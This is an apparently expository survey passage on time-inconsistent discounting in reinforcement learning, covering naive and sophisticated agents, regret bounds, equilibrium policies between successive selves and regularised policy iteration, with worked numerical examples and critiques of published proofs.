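This also changes the timing of the reversal in the running example. Through step 4, a quasi-hyperbolic agent with these parameters prefers the reward of 16 at step 8 to the reward of 10 at step 5. At step 4, it values them at 5.25 and 4.5. The agent switches at step 5, when the 10 is available immediately and the 16 is worth 5.83. The hyperbolic agent switches at step 2, three steps before it can act on the change.

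Constant-horizon weights can produce a reversal towards patience. Suppose an agent gives full weight to rewards fewer than four steps away and ignores the rest. At steps 2, 3 and 4, it counts the 10 at step 5 but not the 16 at step 8, so it plans to take the 10. At step 5, the 16 also gets full weight, and the agent waits for it. The ratio of the later reward's weight to the earlier one's has risen from 0 to 1, passing the reward ratio of 0.625 in the opposite direction from the hyperbolic case. An agent with a fixed lifetime also has a cut-off, but its date doesn't change. If the lifetime extends past step 8, the agent plans for the 16 from the beginning.

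### An agent that cares only about the present

An agent with γ = 0 gives weight 1 to the present step's reward and 0 to all later rewards. In this case, the formal definition of time inconsistency does not match the ordinary idea of an agent at odds with itself. Lattimore and Hutter define geometric discounting with γ strictly above 0, so their general claim that it is time-consistent does not cover this agent.

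At step 1 the weights for dates 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0. At step 2 the weights for dates 2 and 3 are 1 and 0. The condition fails at date 2 because no multiple of 0 equals 1. The definition fails as well, because the two sets of weights can produce different sets of optimal policies. If the agent can choose at step 2 between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, both choices are optimal under the step 1 weights, which give date 2 a weight of 0, but only the reward of 1 is optimal under the step 2 weights.

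Yet the agent never strictly prefers a future at one step and strictly rejects it at a later one. At step 1 it is indifferent to what happens at step 2. If it planned to take the reward of 0, it would drop the plan on reaching step 2, but it would lose no value by the weights of step 1. The agent satisfies the product rule as an equation, because both sides are zero for two different dates. The Bellman equation also holds, since the value of a state is just the best immediate reward.

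An agent with a fixed lifetime also has weights of zero, but it passes the test because it gives zero weight to the same dates at every step. After its last step, all its weights are zero and it is indifferent to everything, as it always was to what came after that step. The 2011 paper excludes this case by requiring at least one positive weight, while the later version allows it.

Under a weaker definition that ruled out only strict disagreement between steps, the agent with γ = 0 would count as consistent, and no other entry in the table would change. The delay-based hyperbolic, quasi-hyperbolic and longer constant-horizon agents fail under either definition, because for each of them there are two rewards whose strict ranking reverses as time passes.

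## What an agent does when it does not foresee its change of preference

A discount matrix that fails the consistency test can make an agent reverse its preferences, but what the agent then does also depends on what it expects its future preferences to be. A naive agent expects them to stay the same.

### The naive policy

At every step, a naive agent works out which policy is best under that step's discount weights and takes that policy's first action. The resulting behaviour, which Lattimore and Hutter call the mixed policy, combines the first actions of these policies. If the discount matrix is consistent, the agent does exactly as well as it would have by following its initial plan.

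Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write down the naive agent's mistake for hyperbolic weights in a Markov decision process. Leaving out the random noise in their version, let Q(s, a, n) be the value of action a in state s when the agent regards that state as n steps away:

Q(s, a, n) = r(s, a)/(1 + κn) + expected Q(s′, a′, n + 1)

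Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. A naive agent predicts a′ by maximising Q(s′, a′, n + 1), so it applies its current preferences to a later choice. When it reaches s′, it maximises Q(s′, a′, 0) instead, which can favour a different action. The agent can therefore mispredict its own action even if it knows the environment perfectly.

The mistake can leave the agent worse off than if it had never made a plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of an agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 1. The agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1. If it then exercises at the next step, it receives −16, followed by 30 one step later. It can also go home for 0, either at the start or after buying the membership. At step 0, buying the membership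 and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At step 1, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. By the weights of step 0, buying the membership and exercising is worth 1, going home at the start is worth 0, and buying the membership and then going home, as the naive agent does, is worth −1.

Skalse and Abate point out that it is no longer clear which policy is best. Going home is the right choice by the agent's weights at step 1, and someone who calls it a mistake is judging it by the agent's weights at step 0.

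An observer can also misread what a naive agent values. Evans and colleagues simulate an agent whose shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The agent values the café more and sets out for it, but stops for doughnuts when it gets close to the shop. In one set of three episodes, the agent ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once. A statistical model that allowed for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that assumed time consistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

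### Putting off a reward forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a naive agent does as badly as possible. At each step the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t + 1), so 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. Continuing gives nothing, and the agent can collect only one reward.

Suppose that the agent has constant-horizon weights with H = 2, so it counts the present step and the next one fully and ignores everything later. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to continue and stop at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and continues again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never stops and earns nothing. (An agent that foresaw its own later choices would stop at step 1 or step 2.)

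A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 values the same options as follows, with weights counted from step 0:

| Stop at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.833 |
| Reward × 0.9^t | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.492 |

The agent plans to stop at step 3 and does so. At that step, it can take a reward of 0.75 immediately or wait one step for 0.8, which is worth only 0.72 after discounting.

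A naive agent with delay-based hyperbolic weights is also time-inconsistent, but it eventually stops in this example, so inconsistency alone does not cause endless postponement. No future reward exceeds 1, and any wait multiplies its weight by 1/(1 + κ) or less. Stopping at once is therefore best as soon as t/(t + 1) reaches 1/(1 + κ), which happens by step 1/κ, rounded up. With κ = 0.1, this bound means the agent must stop by step 10, and it actually stops at step 3. The two-step agent never stops because it gives the next step the same weight as the present one, however often it has waited.

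Quasi-hyperbolic agents postpone an action when its cost is immediate and its benefit comes later. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) analyses this case, following work by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Suppose a task costs 6 when the agent does it and brings a later benefit of 30, which shrinks by 1 with each step of delay. The agent gives half weight to everything after the present step (β = 0.5 and γ = 1). Doing the task now is worth 0.5 × 30 − 6 = 9, doing it at the next step is worth 0.5 × (30 − 1 − 6) = 11.5, and waiting two steps is worth 11. The agent therefore plans to do the task at the next step, but when that step arrives, waiting one more step is again better by 2.5. It keeps postponing until a deadline forces it to act. If the deadline is at step 10, the result is worth 7 by the weights of step 0, less than the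 9 from doing the task immediately. The same kind of agent acts too early when the reward comes first, as it did when it took 6 at step 1 after planning to wait for 10 at step 2.

A consistent agent can also postpone forever if it has no discounting and no last step. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that works for √n days in a row can then take n days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a longer lifetime, it is best to work longer before resting, and with an unlimited lifetime the agent works forever and earns nothing. This happens because every plan to stop working is worse than another plan to stop later, whereas the two-step agent postpones because it keeps replacing the plan that was best at the previous step.

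### Measuring the loss

Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss from inconsistency as regret, which is the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the naive agent actually does, both calculated with the weights of step 1. In the postponement example, the two-step agent's best plan is worth 2/3 and its actual behaviour is worth 0, so its regret is 2/3.

Their continuity theorem limits the regret when the weights change little from one step to the next. Let Δ(k) be the total difference between the lists of weights at steps k and k + 1, over the dates that lie ahead:

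Δ(k) = sum over all dates t ≥ k + 1 of |d(k, t) − d(k + 1, t)|

Choose a tolerance ε, which may be zero. Let T be the first step from which no policy can expect to collect more than ε, by the weights of step 1. Then, for rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T − 1)

The two-step agent gives weight to dates 1 and 2 at step 1, and to dates 2 and 3 at step 2. From date 2 onwards, the two lists differ only at date 3, so Δ(1) = 1. Each later difference is also 1. With ε = 0, T is 3, because at step 1 the agent gives no weight to rewards from date 3 on. The bound is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, three times the actual regret. This bound is uninformative, because an agent that counts only two rewards of at most 1 cannot lose more than 2 in any environment. The theorem is more useful when the differences are small. For example, it shows that rounding errors in a list of geometric weights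 can cause only a small regret.

Rescaling the lists also changes the bound, but not the agent's behaviour. Geometric weights written as γ^(t − k) give Δ(k) = 1 at every step, even though the agent never changes its plan. The same preferences written as γ^t give Δ(k) = 0 and a regret of zero. Multiplying each list by the positive number that brings it closest to the others, while keeping the weights between 0 and 1, gives the tightest bound.

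The proof compares the naive agent's behaviour with the plan it holds at each step. The shortfall is the amount by which the plan's value exceeds the behaviour's. At step 1, the shortfall under that step's weights is the regret. Replacing the weights of step k with the weights of step k + 1 lowers the shortfall by at most Δ(k), because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then replacing the plan of step k with the plan of step k + 1 cannot lower the shortfall, because the new plan is the best one under the new weights. Making both replacements for each k from 1 to T − 1 shows that the regret is at most the sum of the Δ(k) plus the shortfall at step T.

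The published proof then takes the shortfall at step T to be at most ε. This does not follow, because T is defined with the weights of step 1, and the shortfall with those of step T. In the postponement example, ε is 0, but at step 3 the agent plans to collect 4/5 and will collect nothing. The bound still holds. If the dates from T onwards have gained weight since step 1, the gain must come from the differences between successive lists, and a date-by-date calculation shows that the bound needs to count those differences only once. In the 2011 version of the theorem, Lattimore and Hutter added the difference between the lists of steps 1 and T as a separate term, which makes the bound for the two-step agent 4 instead of 2.

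### An agent that loses almost as much as the bound allows

Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the regret nearly equals the bound. The agent gives the present step a weight of 0 and every later step before T a weight of 1. From step 2 on, the agent can either leave through an exit or continue for no reward at each step. If T = 12, the exit at step 2 pays 0.99 at every step from 2 to 11, and the exit at step 3 pays 0.9999 at every step from 3 to 11. Each later exit pays slightly more per step than the one before.

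At step 1 the agent plans to leave at step 2, which is worth 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. When step 2 arrives, it no longer gives any weight to the reward of that step. Leaving now is worth 9 × 0.99 = 8.91, and leaving at step 3 is worth 9 × 0.9999 = 8.9991, so it continues. It does the same at every later exit. It collects only a reward of 0.01 at step 12, to which it gave no weight at step 1, so its regret is 9.9.

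Nearly all of the bound comes from the weight on one date at each step, which drops from 1 to 0 when that date becomes the present. Ten such drops contribute 10. At step 11 the agent also gives step 12 a weight of 0.01, so that it still prefers to continue. This weight adds 0.01 when it appears and 0.01 when it disappears, which brings the bound to 10.02. No general bound that uses only the summed differences can be much smaller, but few agents give no weight to the immediate reward. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment produces the largest regret for a given discount matrix.

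### Planning with a cut-off

A more common source of inconsistency is limited computation. An agent may have consistent weights but be able to search only N steps ahead. It behaves as if every reward beyond the cut-off had a weight of zero, and the cut-off moves forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter apply their theorem to this case. Between steps k and k + 1, only one new date, k + N, enters the search range, so Δ(k) is the weight of that date. The sum of these differences is small if N is large and the weights have a finite sum.

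Their paper sums the weights of dates N to 2N − 2, but these limits appear to be slightly wrong. At step 1 the agent sees dates 1 to N, so T is N + 1 and the sum should cover dates N + 1 to 2N. In the postponement example, with N = 2 and no discounting inside the search, the corrected sum is 2, which matches the direct calculation, while the printed limits give 1. For γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the corrected sum is 0.046 and the printed one is 0.051. Both are small compared with the largest possible total of 9 and approach zero as N grows, so the correction does not change the conclusion.

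The depth that an agent needs rises quickly with its patience:

| γ | Search depth | Bound on regret | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.046 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 23.7 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.65 | 99 |

The regret in the table leaves out rewards beyond the first cut-off, because the agent gives them no weight at step 1. A designer who wants the agent to act on the full list of weights can lose those rewards as well. For γ = 0.9 and N = 50, losing them adds at most 0.046, so the total loss is at most 0.093, or about 1 per cent of 9.

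This additional loss can be much larger than the regret when the search is short. Consider the earlier process in which an agent can take 4 at any step or earn 1000 with the sixth move in a row. If γ = 0.9 and the search covers five steps, an agent at the start never sees the 1000 and takes the 4 every time. It never changes its plan and has no regret by its own shortened list of weights, but by the full weights it gets 40 instead of about 1260.

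Discounting inside the search matters as much as the depth. In the postponement example, an agent that looks only two steps ahead but discounts with γ = 0.9 compares the value of stopping with the value of waiting: 0.5 with 0.6 at step 1, 0.667 with 0.675 at step 2, and 0.75 with 0.72 at step 3. It stops at step 3, as it would with unlimited search. Fixed-depth search is therefore harmless when the discount weights are close to zero before the cut-off, or when nothing beyond the cut-off would change the agent's present choice. It is dangerous when the agent gives full weight to everything within its search depth and there is always a slightly better reward at the limit of that depth.

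An agent can also estimate the value of the state in which its search ends. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites a bound on the loss of agents that search H steps ahead, take the first action and search again. The bound is proportional to γ^H times the largest error in the estimated values. A good estimate can make up for a shallow search, although the guarantee gets weaker as γ approaches 1.

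Programs for two-player games often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare among them. They suggest the reason is that few games have rewards like those in the postponement example, though they offer no measurements. Many such programs also score the positions at the end of their search, which may be another reason.

### Simulations with three discount functions

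In 2017, Lamont and colleagues tested naive planning in 200-step runs of the process with rewards of 4 and 1000. Their agent knew the environment exactly, so any change of plan had to come from its weights or its search. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. An exploration constant controls how often the search tries other actions.

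| Weights | Values tested | Search depth | Exploration constant | Samples | Actions that broke the previous plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | none |
| Hyperbolic, by delay | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 at κ = 1.8, otherwise none |
| Power | p = 1.01 | 7 | 0.001 | 100,000 | none |

The geometric agent kept to its plans even at γ = 0.5, where it wavered between the two rewards. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then make the six moves to the reward of 1000. It took the 4, then made the same plan again, and finished with a total of 792 instead of the 33,000 it could have earned. At every other κ, the agent either always took the 4 or always moved on.

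The two published versions of the paper differ on how κ affects the agent's behaviour. In the full paper, the agent is shortsighted for κ up to 1.8 and farsighted above that. In the extended abstract, it is farsighted below 1.8 and shortsighted from 1.8 upwards. The extended abstract is probably right, because a larger κ reduces the weight of distant rewards.

The power agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two rewards, and finally collected the reward of 1000 every time, for a total of 15,412. Lamont and colleagues attributed the change to the growing horizon of power discounting.

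The printed formulas do not explain the procrastination at κ = 1.8 or the power agent's early shortsightedness. With κ = 1.8, moving on at once brings the 1000 after five steps, worth 1000/(1 + 9) = 100. Taking the 4 first and then moving on is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 10.8) = 88.7. An exact planner would therefore move on at once, both here and at every other κ in the experiment. By the same calculation, procrastination begins only when κ exceeds about 8. The power agent should also move on from the start, since at step 1 the 1000 is worth about 164 and taking the 4 throughout its seven-step search is worth about 10. Some of the reported behaviour must come from the search or the code. The simulations show a planner that procrastinates, but they are poor evidence for the parameter values at which hyperbolic or power weights cause shortsightedness.

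The test for inconsistency was also narrow. Lamont and colleagues compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, because plans deep in the search tree were unreliable. This misses cases where the agent changes its plan several steps before acting on the change. In the earlier choice between 10 and 16, the hyperbolic agent switches to the 10 at step 2 but takes it only at step 5. That action matches its plan at step 4, so the test would find no inconsistency.

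*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) later compared two designs for learning agents with non-geometric weights in much larger environments, Atari video games. The baseline, a 2019 design by William Fedus and colleagues for hyperbolic discounting, uses the same policy at every step. The new agent counts its weights from the start of the episode and can act differently in the same state at different steps, so it is time-consistent. Moghimi and colleagues report that it performed notably better than the baseline on the Atari games and reached high returns faster in a simpler environment.

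Part of the gain may come from greater patience rather than from consistency. With hyperbolic weights counted from a fixed start, the time-consistent agent becomes more patient as it plays, while the baseline restarts its steep discounting at every step. A game score is an undiscounted sum of points, so greater patience could raise it even if the baseline never abandoned a plan.

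## Agents that foresee their change of preference

Naive agents lose reward because they expect their later selves to follow plans that those selves then abandon. A sophisticated agent knows the discount weights it will use at every later step, so it can predict which plans it would abandon. Strotz identified two ways for a person to use this knowledge. The person can act now to take options away from later selves, which economists call precommitment, or can choose the best plan that no later self would abandon.

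### Binding a later self or planning around it

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate precommitment with a recovering alcoholic who becomes shortsighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning. In the running example, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 can take 10 at step 5 or wait for 16 at step 8, and it could precommit by locking away the 10. At step 0 it values the 16 more highly by 0.11, so it would give up at most 0.11 in immediate reward for the lock. At step 1 it values the two rewards equally, so the lock is worth nothing to it. From step 2 onwards it wants to remove the lock, and at step 5 it would give up as much as 6 in reward to break it, because it then values the two rewards at 10 and 4. The agent therefore has to install the lock at step 0, and the lock only works if breaking it requires giving up far more reward than installing it.

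Without a lock, foresight makes no difference in this example, since nothing the agent does before step 5 affects the outcome. It does help in the gym example of Skalse and Abate, where the naive agent ends up with −1. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would skip the exercise, so it never buys the membership and ends up with 0. It cannot carry out the plan of buying the membership and exercising, which is worth 1 at step 0. As the economist Robert Pollak pointed out in *Consistent Planning* (1968), a person who cannot precommit has to treat some feasible outcomes as out of reach, because a later self would not follow the plan.

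Foresight can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent can collect one of four rewards: 4 at step 1, 7 at step 2, 12 at step 3 or 20 at step 4. At each step, it gives half weight to all later rewards. The naive agent plans to wait for the 20, but at step 3 it prefers 12 now to half of 20, so it takes the 12. The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 12 at step 3. At step 2 it would therefore be choosing between 7 and half of 12, and would take the 7. At step 1 it is choosing between 4 and half of 7, so it takes the 4. By the weights of step 1, the naive agent's 12 is worth 6, so its mistaken belief that it would wait for the 20 leaves it 2 better off than the sophisticated agent.

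### The game between selves

To find the best plan that an agent will actually follow, economists, among them Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in 1973, treated the agent's successive selves as players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Each step has its own player, which chooses only that step's action but aims to maximise the whole stream of rewards, using that step's weights.

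Their example has three steps. At step 1 the agent can stop for a reward of 4 or continue for a reward of 1. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and receive 3 at step 3. The self at step 1 gives the three dates weights of 2, 1 and 2. The self at step 2 gives the last two dates weights of 3 and 1. (Weights above 1 do no harm here, because only the proportions matter.)

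| Course of action | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no choice left |
| Continue, then take the 3 at once | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait for the 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last choice. At step 2 the agent would compare 9 with 6 and take the 3 at once. The self at step 1 can predict this, so it knows it cannot carry out the plan worth 9. It can get 8 by stopping or 5 by continuing, so it stops. A naive agent would continue, hoping for 9, and end up with 5. An agent that could commit to the plan would get 9, so a commitment device is worth up to 1 to the self at step 1.

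The general form of this solution is an equilibrium policy. Let V(k, h, π) be the value, by the weights of step k, of following policy π after history h. Then π is an equilibrium policy if, for every step k and every history h that leads up to it,

V(k, h, π) ≥ V(k, h, π′)

for every policy π′ that differs from π only in the action at step k. The condition also covers histories that never occur under π. In the example the agent never reaches step 2, but what it would do there is its reason for stopping.

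If the discount matrix is time-consistent, all the players want the same thing, and Lattimore and Hutter show that an equilibrium policy has the same value as an optimal one. An agent with an inconsistent matrix has to know exactly what weights it will use at every future step in order to play the equilibrium.

### Why an equilibrium policy exists

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it can't be applied directly to an agent that runs forever. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent still has at least one equilibrium policy for any discount matrix, under the assumptions of their consistency theorem (chiefly that there are finitely many actions and that the value of late rewards shrinks to zero).

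For each n, the proof first shortens the game by changing the environment so that every reward after step n is zero. Choices after step n then no longer matter, so backward induction from step n gives an equilibrium policy for the shortened game.

We next find a policy that these solutions approach. We list all possible histories, shortest first. The agent has finitely many actions, so infinitely many of the solutions must choose the same action after the first history. Among those, infinitely many must also agree about the second history, and so on down the list. This produces a policy π and a sequence of solutions that agree with π for longer and longer. The property that makes this possible is called compactness.

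We still have to check that π is an equilibrium policy of the original game. Suppose it isn't. Then some self could gain δ > 0 by changing its one action. Choose a shortened game whose solution agrees with π for so long that everything afterwards is worth much less than δ to that self. The same change would then be a gain in the shortened game too, which is impossible because backward induction solved that game.

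### More than one equilibrium

In the postponement example, where stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t + 1) and the agent counts only the present step and the next, the naive agent never stops. The game between the agent's selves has exactly two equilibrium policies, stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step. The present self continues if the next self will stop, because waiting brings a slightly larger reward within the horizon. It stops if the next self will continue, because any later reward falls outside the horizon, so the choices have to alternate. An agent following the odd policy stops at once and collects 1/2, while an agent following the even policy collects 2/3 at step 2.

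The shortened games in the existence proof show where the two policies come from. If the last reward is at step 99, the agent would stop there, so it continues at step 98, stops at step 97, and so on back to step 1, where it stops. If the last reward is at step 100, the same reasoning makes it stop at the even steps. Each shortened game has one solution for the steps up to its last reward, but as n grows, the solutions alternate between stopping at odd steps and stopping at even steps, so they don't converge.

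Lattimore and Hutter state that the equilibrium policy is unique if no player gives two different policies the same value. This is right when there is a last step, because backward induction then never has to break a tie, but the condition doesn't seem to be enough when there is no last step. Suppose the agent in the postponement example also gives a weight of 0.1 to the reward two steps away, 0.01 to the one after that, and so on. Stopping at different dates then always has different values, yet both alternating policies are still equilibria, because a self whose successor will continue still prefers at least 1/2 now to less than a tenth of a later reward.

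Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the self at step 1 can choose the even policy, which it prefers, because it moves first. But the self at step 2 will only stop if it expects the self at step 3 to continue. If the self at step 2 can also choose a policy, it prefers the odd one, which gives 3/4 at step 3 instead of 2/3 at step 2. The self at step 3 would switch back for the same reason, and the agent would never stop. An agent that can choose among equilibria at every step therefore has the same problem as the naive agent. Lattimore and Hutter leave open how the selves should choose, and count the difficulty as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

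### Choices that no single list of weights explains

A sophisticated agent cannot always be described as an ordinary maximiser with a different, more moderate list of weights. Lattimore and Hutter show this with a variation on the three-step game. Chance first sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On the left it plays the three-step game as before. On the right the game is the same, except that the reward for finishing at the second step is 1 instead of 3.

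Both sides offer the streams 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3. On the left the agent stops, as before, and receives 4, 0, 0. On the right its next self no longer has a reason to finish early, so the agent continues and receives 1, 1, 3. No list of weights can make the agent strictly prefer each stream to the other.

The published proof does not account for lists of weights that make the agent indifferent. With weights of 3, 3 and 2, both streams are worth 12, so the equilibrium policy is one of several optimal policies. Raising the reward for stopping on the right from 4 to 4.2 fixes the example. The sophisticated agent still continues there, because continuing is worth 9 and stopping is worth 8.4, but the only list that fits both choices gives every date a weight of zero.

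The two sides differ only in a reward that the agent never collects. A maximiser with fixed weights would ignore a change in an option it was going to reject anyway. A sophisticated agent responds to the change because the option can tempt a later self. For the same reason, it may give up reward to have an option removed.

### Policies that depend only on the state

An equilibrium policy in the sense of Lattimore and Hutter may depend on the date and the full history. In a Markov decision process, one would like a policy that depends only on the current state, and under geometric discounting an optimal policy can have this form. An equilibrium policy of this form may not exist unless the agent is allowed to randomise.

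The earlier example of a task with an immediate cost and a later benefit shows why. To the present self, doing the task now is worth 9, and having it done n steps from now is worth 12 − n/2. If the policy is always to do the task, the present self gains by leaving it to the next one, which is worth 11.5. If the policy is never to do it, the present self gains by doing it. Neither rule is an equilibrium. But suppose that each self does the task with probability 1/6. The expected delay after waiting is then six steps, waiting is also worth 9, and no self can gain by changing its behaviour. (A deterministic policy works if it can use the date, for instance by doing the task at every sixth step.)

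Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing happens with hyperbolic weights. They construct an environment without a fixed maximum length in which every sophisticated policy must randomise. Economists encountered the problem earlier in models of saving. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, recall that Peleg and Yaari built a simple finite game with no deterministic equilibrium that depends only on the current stock of wealth. Steven Goldman later showed that such games do have equilibria if the policy may depend on the past.

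*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a randomised equilibrium exists for general delay-based weights in environments with finitely many states and a continuous range of actions. The weights and the largest possible rewards must have a finite sum, and a small change in the action must change the reward and the transition probabilities only slightly. An earlier result by Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak allowed more general states but only quasi-hyperbolic weights.

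The proof adds a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over actions. With the bonus, the best response to the later selves is always a single smooth distribution:

probability density of action a ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here Q(a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value, by the present self's weights, of what the later selves will do. Because the best response changes continuously with the policy, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees a policy that is a best response to itself. Bayraktar and colleagues then let λ shrink to zero and show that these policies have a limit that is an equilibrium of the original problem. With geometric weights, some deterministic policy does as well as any randomised one.

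### Continuous time and models of saving

In continuous time, a self has no immediate successor, because there is a third moment between any two. A choice made at a single moment has no effect on the total reward. Ekeland and Lazrak therefore let each self control a short interval. A policy is an equilibrium if, as the interval shrinks to zero, the present self does best by following the policy it expects later selves to use.

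They apply this definition to a planner who divides output between consumption and capital. Let h(t) be the weight for a delay of t, c(t) the consumption that the policy leads to, u the satisfaction from it, and v(k) the value of starting with capital k. Along an equilibrium path,

u(c(0)) + v′(k) × (rate of change of capital) = −∫ h′(t) u(c(t)) dt

and present consumption maximises the left side. With exponential weights h(t) = e^(−δt), the right side is δ × v(k) and this is the continuous-time Bellman equation, known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. With other weights, the right side depends on consumption at every future date, so no equation that looks only at the present state and its surroundings can replace it.

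Ekeland and Lazrak find many equilibria here too. In their application, a government adds up the welfare of successive generations and discounts at a different rate from its citizens. The economy can settle at any level of capital within an interval, depending on what successive governments expect of one another. If the two rates are equal, the interval shrinks to a point. To choose among the equilibria, Ekeland and Lazrak require that no later government would want to renegotiate, which selects the equilibrium with the most capital. The postponement example has no such equilibrium, because its selves would renegotiate at every step.

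Economists have more often used quasi-hyperbolic weights because models with them are easier to solve. David Laibson showed that a sophisticated saver with these weights saves less than one who discounts exponentially, according to Benthall and Lujan's *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). Christopher Harris and Laibson proved that an equilibrium exists, and Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model.

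A sophisticated agent can be hard to tell from a naive one in such models. In *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024), an investor, whether naive or sophisticated, evaluates a portfolio at regular intervals and aims for the same distribution of returns in every period. The sophisticated investor behaves exactly like a naive one with a different value of β, so an observer who saw only the investments could not infer both β and how much the investor foresees.

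### Searching for an equilibrium by iteration

Policy iteration is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. Starting from any policy, the agent computes the value of each state, switches to the actions that are best by those values, and repeats. With geometric weights, each round improves the policy or leaves it as good, so the values approach the optimum. This argument does not apply when the agent is looking for an equilibrium. In the task example, the best response to "always do it" is to wait, and the best response to "never do it" is to do it, so policy iteration alternates between the two rules.

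An entropy bonus can stabilise the process. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, prove that policy iteration with the bonus converges to an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They first show that the change from one round to the next keeps shrinking, so the values must have a limit, and then that this limit is an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. They used this approach because they could not show that each round brings an improvement and did not know beforehand that an equilibrium existed. The result applies to continuous time with a fixed end date, where the agent controls the average direction of a random process but not the size of its fluctuations.

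Without an end date, convergence can fail. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two states. In the bad state the agent loses 2 at every step. It also chooses a probability a of escaping to a state where nothing more happens, and loses a further 4a for doing so. The weight for a delay of k steps is the average of 0.99^k and 0.01^k, and λ is 0.01. The agent's choice depends on x, the value it gives now to being in the bad state at the next step. If x is below −4, escaping is worth the extra loss, and the agent escapes almost at once. But if all later selves escape quickly, x is only about −3.04, so the present self prefers to leave the escape to them. If all later selves also put off escaping, x falls to about −51, and escaping is worth the extra loss again.

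Policy iteration that starts from zero ends up alternating between these two values. The problem has a single equilibrium, at x of about −3.998, where the agent is nearly indifferent and escapes with an average probability of just under one half. Policy iteration moves away from this equilibrium even when it starts very close to it.

Cao and Wang also prove a positive result. Exponential convergence holds, and the equilibrium with the bonus is unique, if the weights are averages of geometric weights whose discount factors are all small enough, along with some conditions on rewards and transitions. How small depends on λ. After n rounds, the most that a self could gain by deviating in the original problem, without the bonus, is at most a constant times

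λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × (initial error)

where θ is below 1 when the condition holds. (In states with large rewards, the permitted gain is larger in proportion.) A smaller λ brings the result closer to a true equilibrium but raises θ, so convergence gets slower and eventually loses its guarantee. That is awkward for agents with long horizons, since the guarantee requires them to discount steeply or to accept a large distortion from the bonus. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) tries to avoid the distortion by learning a policy that does not randomise, which requires solving a two-stage fixed-point problem.

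### Computing policies without a Bellman recursion

Ko and Huh compute equilibrium policies without any table or network of values. Their method relies on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s that describes good control through the costate. The costate is the amount by which the total future reward would rise if the present state increased slightly. An agent that knows the costate can choose its action by maximising

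immediate reward + costate × (rate at which the action changes the state)

with a further term if the action also affects the randomness.

The method has two stages. In the first, a neural network learns a rough policy. The program simulates many runs from various starting dates, adds up the rewards using the weights that apply at each starting date, and adjusts the network to raise the total. The second stage chooses the action for a particular date and state. The program simulates many more runs from there under the rough policy, again with weights counted from that date, and differentiates each run's weighted total with respect to the initial state. The average of these derivatives estimates the costate, and the program picks the action that maximises the expression above.

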